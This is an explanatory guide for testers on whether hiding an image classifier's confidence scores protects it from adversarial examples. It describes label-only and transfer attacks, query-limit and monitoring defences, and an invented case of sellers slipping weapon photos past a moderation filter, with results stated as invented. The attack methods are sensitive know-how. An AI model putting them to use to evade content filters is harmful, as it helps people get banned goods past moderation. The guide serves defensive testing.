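A classifier gives a picture the same label whether or not it shows its confidence scores. If an altered pig within the perturbation limit gets the label "airliner" while the scores are visible, it still gets that label after the owner hides them. Hiding scores therefore removes no adversarial examples. It can only make them harder to find, and a tester has to measure how much harder. A sensible order of work is:

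1. List everything the service returns.
2. Attack it with methods made for that access.
3. Compare the results with those of score-based attacks at the same query count and perturbation limit.
4. Try adversarial examples made on another model.
5. Decide which other defences the service needs.

### What the service returns

A service that shows users only a label may still return scores through an older version of its interface, a debugging field or a mobile app that uses the same model, so the tester should check every route to the model.

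| Output | What an attacker can learn | Attacks to test with |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | The fitness of any candidate for any target class | Score-based |
| Top few scores | The correct class's score, and the target's once it enters the list | Score-based and label-only |
| Ranked list without scores | Whether the target class is moving up | Attacks that use ranks, and label-only |
| Rounded scores | Larger changes in a score | Score-based and label-only |
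| Labels above a threshold that the user sets | The score itself, from repeated queries | Score-based |
| Top label | Which side of the decision boundary a picture is on | Label-only |

An adjustable threshold can reveal hidden scores, which is easy to overlook. If a service returns a label only when its score is above a minimum chosen by the user, an attacker can find one picture's score to within 0.001 in ten queries by halving the possible range each time. A genetic algorithm needs only one query per child to check whether it is fitter than the elite, with the minimum set to the elite's score. A threshold fixed by the owner reveals much less, because it only determines where one boundary lies.

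Real services often return more than a label. Suya and colleagues reported in 2023 that Clarifai's models returned scores for up to 200 classes. This cap hides no scores if a classifier has fewer than 200 classes. Google's image service used tens of thousands of labels, so ordinary customers would have had little use for a full list of scores. Services change their outputs, so a tester should record what the service returns on the day of the test.

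### Attacks that suit the access

When a classifier returns only the label, GenAttack fails because its candidates all score the same, and this would happen even if the classifier were very fragile. Gradient attacks have a similar problem with defences that hide gradients, such as reduced colour depth, though GenAttack usually got past that one. In both cases the attack loses the information it needs, but the adversarial examples still exist.

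A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack could have succeeded with the access it had. To check this, a tester can run it on an undefended classifier that returns the same kind of output. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the service is almost no evidence that the service is robust.

Label-only attacks belong in every test, even when a service returns some scores. In tests by Suya and colleagues, one of them, SignFlip, beat the top-score attacks.

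### Label-only attacks before 2026

HopSkipJump, from 2019, starts from a misclassified picture and uses binary search to find the decision boundary between it and the original. It then queries noisy copies of the boundary picture and uses their labels to estimate which direction leads away from the correct class. The attack steps that way and searches back towards the original, usually reaching a closer point on the boundary.

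RayS, which Chen and Gu published in 2020, suits a limit on the largest pixel change. It considers only patterns d in which every colour value moves up or down by the same amount, and measures

g(d) = the smallest r for which the model misclassifies x + r·d.

An attacker can use binary search to find the distance to the decision boundary along one pattern from labels alone, and so again has a number for ranking patterns.

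Suppose every colour value in the pig picture moves up, and the label changes at r = 0.30. RayS reverses the direction for half of the values. If the label now changes at r = 0.22, RayS keeps the reversal. It then tries reversing quarters, eighths and smaller blocks until r is within the perturbation limit or the queries run out.

### A better starting pattern

DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, is a label-only attack that needs few queries. One of its two improvements on RayS is a better starting direction. RayS starts by moving every colour value up, which is a poor guess. DPAttack splits the original picture into small blocks and breaks each one into coarse and fine wave patterns, as JPEG compression does. It measures how much each pattern varies across the blocks, draws random noise with the same variation, and uses only the noise's direction, up or down, for each colour value.

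Making this pattern takes no queries, and a search that starts from it begins much closer to the boundary. On ResNet-50, the median distance to a wrong label was 0.069 per colour value, compared with 0.318 for uniform random noise and 0.533 for RayS's start. With a limit of 0.05, the search has to reduce that median distance by only 0.019.

DPAttack's second improvement is in how it groups values before reversing their directions. RayS cuts the picture into equal parts, which can split areas that should change together. DPAttack treats each run of neighbouring values with the same direction as one unit, which reduces about 150,000 values to between 6,000 and 20,000 units.

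DPAttack's starting point and its division into runs both help. On a vision transformer with a cap of 500 queries, the attack succeeded on 85.5% of pictures. The rate fell to 70.5% when the attack started from Gaussian noise, and to 77.0% when it used equal parts instead of runs.

The explanation for the better start is less well supported than the result. Liu and colleagues argue that classifiers are most sensitive to the wave patterns that vary most in ordinary pictures. The correlation between sensitivity and variation is 0.81 for the vision transformer's response to brightness but only 0.03 for ResNet-50, although the attack works very well on that model.

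### Finding a direction to one chosen class

RayS works less well when the attacker needs one particular class. If moving along a pattern never produces the label "airliner", however far the attacker goes, that pattern's g(d) is infinite. When every pattern the search tries has an infinite g(d), the search cannot rank them.

*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a photograph of the target class. For each colour value, the attack records whether the airliner photograph is brighter or darker than the pig, which gives a pattern of increases and decreases. It then changes the pig image in that pattern, to the same Euclidean distance from the original as the airliner photograph, and tests the result with one query. If the model returns "airliner", the attack uses RayS's search to shrink the change. Otherwise, it adds noise to the photograph, rotates it, crops it or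 changes its colours, and tests the new pattern.

On ImageNet, the classifier chose the target class 10.1% of the time when the pattern came from a photograph of that class, and 0.5% of the time when it came from a photograph of another class. Varying the photograph also matters, because near-identical patterns tend to fail together.

### Success at equal query counts

The table gives success rates from both 2026 papers. Liu and colleagues attacked 200 pictures, and Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 per data set. The limit is the largest change allowed to any colour value.

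| Task and model | Limit | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | DPAttack | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| | | RayS | 70.5% | 89.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| | | HopSkipJump | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.0% | 21.0% |
| Untargeted, ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.03 | GuidedRay | 46.7% | 67.6% | 88.0% | 93.9% |
| | | RayS | 47.9% | 67.6% | 88.4% | 93.4% |
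| Targeted, CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| | | RayS | 5.2% | 14.1% | 32.3% | 38.9% |
| | | HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 31.8% | 51.8% |
| Targeted, ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| | | RayS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | | HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |

In the untargeted tests on ResNet-50, a tester who used only HopSkipJump would conclude that about four in five pictures were safe at 5,000 queries, but RayS and DPAttack fooled the model on all of them. A weak label-only attack can therefore be as misleading as GenAttack without scores.

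Hiding scores now gives little protection against untargeted attacks on undefended image classifiers. DPAttack, which uses only labels, needed a median of 36 queries when it succeeded, with a cap of 1,000. That is far below the thousands of queries that *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) gives for label-only attacks, and close to the dozens it gives for score-based ones. On a harder target, a large CLIP model classifying the ObjectNet pictures, DPAttack still succeeded on 78.5% of them within the cap.

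Liu and colleagues also tested four commercial image-labelling services at the 0.05 limit and report success on 75% to 100% of pictures, with medians of 21 to 23 queries. These rates may overstate the harm, because with a very large set of labels, the new top label can be another correct description of the same picture.

In targeted attacks, hiding scores still makes a large difference. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time within 10,000 queries, while attacks with all the scores almost always succeeded. GuidedRay reached 40.2% on ImageNet within 5,000 queries, but it could change each pixel by up to 0.2 (51 steps on the 8-bit scale), four times GenAttack's limit. Because the limits differ, the amount by which GuidedRay has narrowed the gap is unknown, but it probably hasn't closed it.

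The gap between score-based and label-only attacks looks smaller on CIFAR-10. GenAttack needed a median of 804 queries at a limit of 0.05, and GuidedRay succeeded on 31.3% of pictures within 1,000 queries at the tighter limit of 0.03. The main comparisons in both 2026 papers are with other label-only attacks, so measuring the gap properly would require running both kinds of attack on the same model and pictures, with the same limit.

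The number of target-class photographs also affects the result. With 30 photographs instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet within 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% to 77.4%. A tester should supply as many photographs as a real attacker could collect, which may be hundreds for a common object but very few for one person's face.

Hiding every score except the top one seems to give an owner most of the protection against targeted attacks that hiding all the scores would. The attack that Suya and colleagues adapted to use only the top score succeeded on just over 30% of pictures, compared with 20% for labels alone and nearly 100% with all scores. The evidence is thin, and better attacks that use only the top score could raise the 30% considerably.

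### Examples made on another model

Hiding a classifier's scores has no effect on a *transfer attack*, which also avoids most queries. The attacker uses the gradients of a model they own to make an adversarial example, then submits it to the target. Different classifiers often make the same mistakes, so some of these examples work the first time.

In targeted tests on DenseNet-201, Suya and colleagues found that one transfer attack succeeded less than 20% of the time after the usual 40 steps but nearly 80% of the time when it ran longer. Another attack's success rate rose from about 75% to about 85%. The extra steps used the attacker's own models, so they needed no queries to the target.

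Many implementations stop as soon as the example fools the attacker's own model, which these results show is too early. But more steps don't always help. Success against a model trained to resist adversarial examples peaked after about ten steps and later fell. A tester who owns the target can save examples at several stages and try them all.

These rates apply when the attacker has a model similar to the target. Public models trained on ImageNet are good substitutes for another ImageNet classifier but much poorer ones for a factory's private defect detector. Suya and colleagues note that success can fall sharply when the two models' training data have little in common, and Liu and colleagues note that it can also fall sharply when their architectures differ. The tester should therefore use the most similar model that an outsider could obtain, and report which model that was.

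An attacker without a similar model could train a copy from the target's answers, but this takes many queries. Suya and colleagues cite a method that uses at least 4 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, which would take about 11 years at 1,000 queries a day. However, the attacker would need to train the copy only once and could then use it on any number of pictures.

### Query limits and monitoring

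A limit on queries works best against attacks that need many of them. In the targeted CIFAR-10 test, GuidedRay succeeded 14.4% of the time with 500 queries and 81.0% with 5,000. But a daily limit of 500 would only make an attacker spread those 5,000 queries over ten days, unless the owner also limited the number of queries on similar pictures. DPAttack succeeded on 55% of the ResNet-50 pictures within 50 queries, so a limit strict enough to stop it would also inconvenience many ordinary users.

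Penalties for particular answers can be more effective. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) points out that designers of label-only attacks usually count every query the same, whatever the answer. A moderation service could count each rejected picture against the account. If it suspended accounts after ten rejections, an attack working near the decision boundary, where about half the queries are rejected, would last about 20 queries.

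A service can also look for streams of similar pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a system that groups similar queries, then examines how the model's scores change over time within each group. An attacker chooses each picture in response to earlier answers, so the scores depend on one another. Successive frames from a security camera are also similar, but their scores should show no such pattern. The service can use the scores this way even when customers never see them.

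The system detected all the attacks in its tests, which included the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, SimBA and Square Attack. It wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless sequences, compared with 42% for an earlier detector. But if only one sequence in 10,000 is an attack, a 6% rate could still give the owner up to 600 false alarms for each real attack.

Monitoring has other limits. An attacker may divide queries among several accounts, and published attacks have evaded particular detectors. An attack that succeeds after 20 or 30 queries also gives a monitor much less to examine than the attacks in these tests, and a transferred example may need only one query.

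### Altering the scores or retraining the model

If a service has to return scores, its owner can alter them instead of hiding them. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, change the returned probabilities by a limited amount to steer an attacker's search in the wrong direction. The top label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't fall. They prefer this to adding random noise, which an attacker can average out by making more queries.

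A defence that changes the scores but keeps the top label can protect a classifier no better than hiding the scores does. At best it makes the scores useless, and the attacker can then switch to a label-only attack, which relies only on the unchanged top label.

Adversarial training changes which labels the model returns. The owner trains it on adversarial examples with their correct labels, so that fewer small changes fool it. Yuan and colleagues tested this with the same network type, data set and limit. GuidedRay's targeted success rate on CIFAR-10 within 5,000 queries fell from 81.0% to 5.7%. It was also 5.7% with a second training method, TRADES.

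Adversarial training gives only partial protection. In untargeted attacks, DPAttack still fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet model on about half of the pictures within 1,000 queries. Javeri and colleagues say that adversarial training often takes a lot of computation and can reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures. But unlike hiding scores, it removes some adversarial examples, so it can also help against attackers who don't need scores.

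### The case for and against hiding scores

A classifier's owner can easily hide its scores by changing what the service returns, without retraining the model or losing accuracy in the top label. Newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries than the one by Ilyas and colleagues, but hiding scores still makes targeted attacks much harder, and some of these attackers will give up.

Hiding scores hurts users who need to know how certain an answer is. A hospital might send every scan with a score between 0.3 and 0.7 to a second doctor, and a moderation team might do the same with doubtful posts. With only a label, they would have to review everything or trust uncertain answers. Coarse bands such as "certain" and "doubtful" would help them, but each band adds a boundary that an attacker can use to detect progress before the label changes.

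Hiding scores can also give the owner false confidence. An owner who sees a score-based attack fail may decide that adversarial training isn't worth doing, although small changes to an input can fool the classifier as easily as before.

Whether to hide the scores therefore depends on what users need and what an attacker would want. If users don't need the scores, the owner has little reason to return them. If users need a measure of certainty, returning only the top score is a reasonable compromise, provided the owner tests the service as though it returned labels alone.

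### A verdict on an invented service

A hypothetical marketplace sorts sellers' photographs into 40 categories and rejects any that its classifier labels "weapons". The marketplace returns only the category and allows each account 1,000 queries a day. A score-based attack has failed, and the owner wants to know whether hiding the scores has made the classifier safe.

The tester takes 200 photographs of weapons that the classifier labels correctly and limits the change to each colour value to 0.05. The owner can turn the scores back on in a private copy of the model, which allows a fair comparison between attacks with and without scores. All the results below are invented.

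| Attack | Scores | Success within 1,000 queries | Within 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack, target "toys" | returned | 60% | 97% |
| GenAttack, target "toys" | hidden | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay, target "toys" | hidden | 10% | 35% |
| DPAttack, any wrong category | hidden | 93% | 100% |
| Transfer from a public model, any wrong category | hidden | 45%, with one query each | not applicable |

GuidedRay shows that hiding the scores helps but doesn't make the classifier robust. With scores hidden, a seller who wants a weapon labelled "toys" has a 10% chance of success in one day and 35% in five days, compared with 60% and 97% if the service returned scores. If the tester had run only GenAttack with hidden scores, the classifier would have looked robust.

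Most sellers who want to get a weapon past the filter won't care which other category it ends up in. DPAttack gives them a 93% chance of succeeding within one day's queries. Almost half of the photographs would also get through on the first attempt with an adversarial example made on a public model, and neither the daily limit nor the hidden scores would prevent that.

The owner should keep the scores hidden, because sellers don't need them, but shouldn't count this as protection against the main threat. Suspending accounts after several "weapons" rejections would interrupt DPAttack early but would do little against transferred examples. To defend against those, the owner needs adversarial training and human checks on listings whose text suggests a weapon. After making these changes, the owner should run all the attacks again, with the suspension rule on and new transfer examples made for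 the retrained model.
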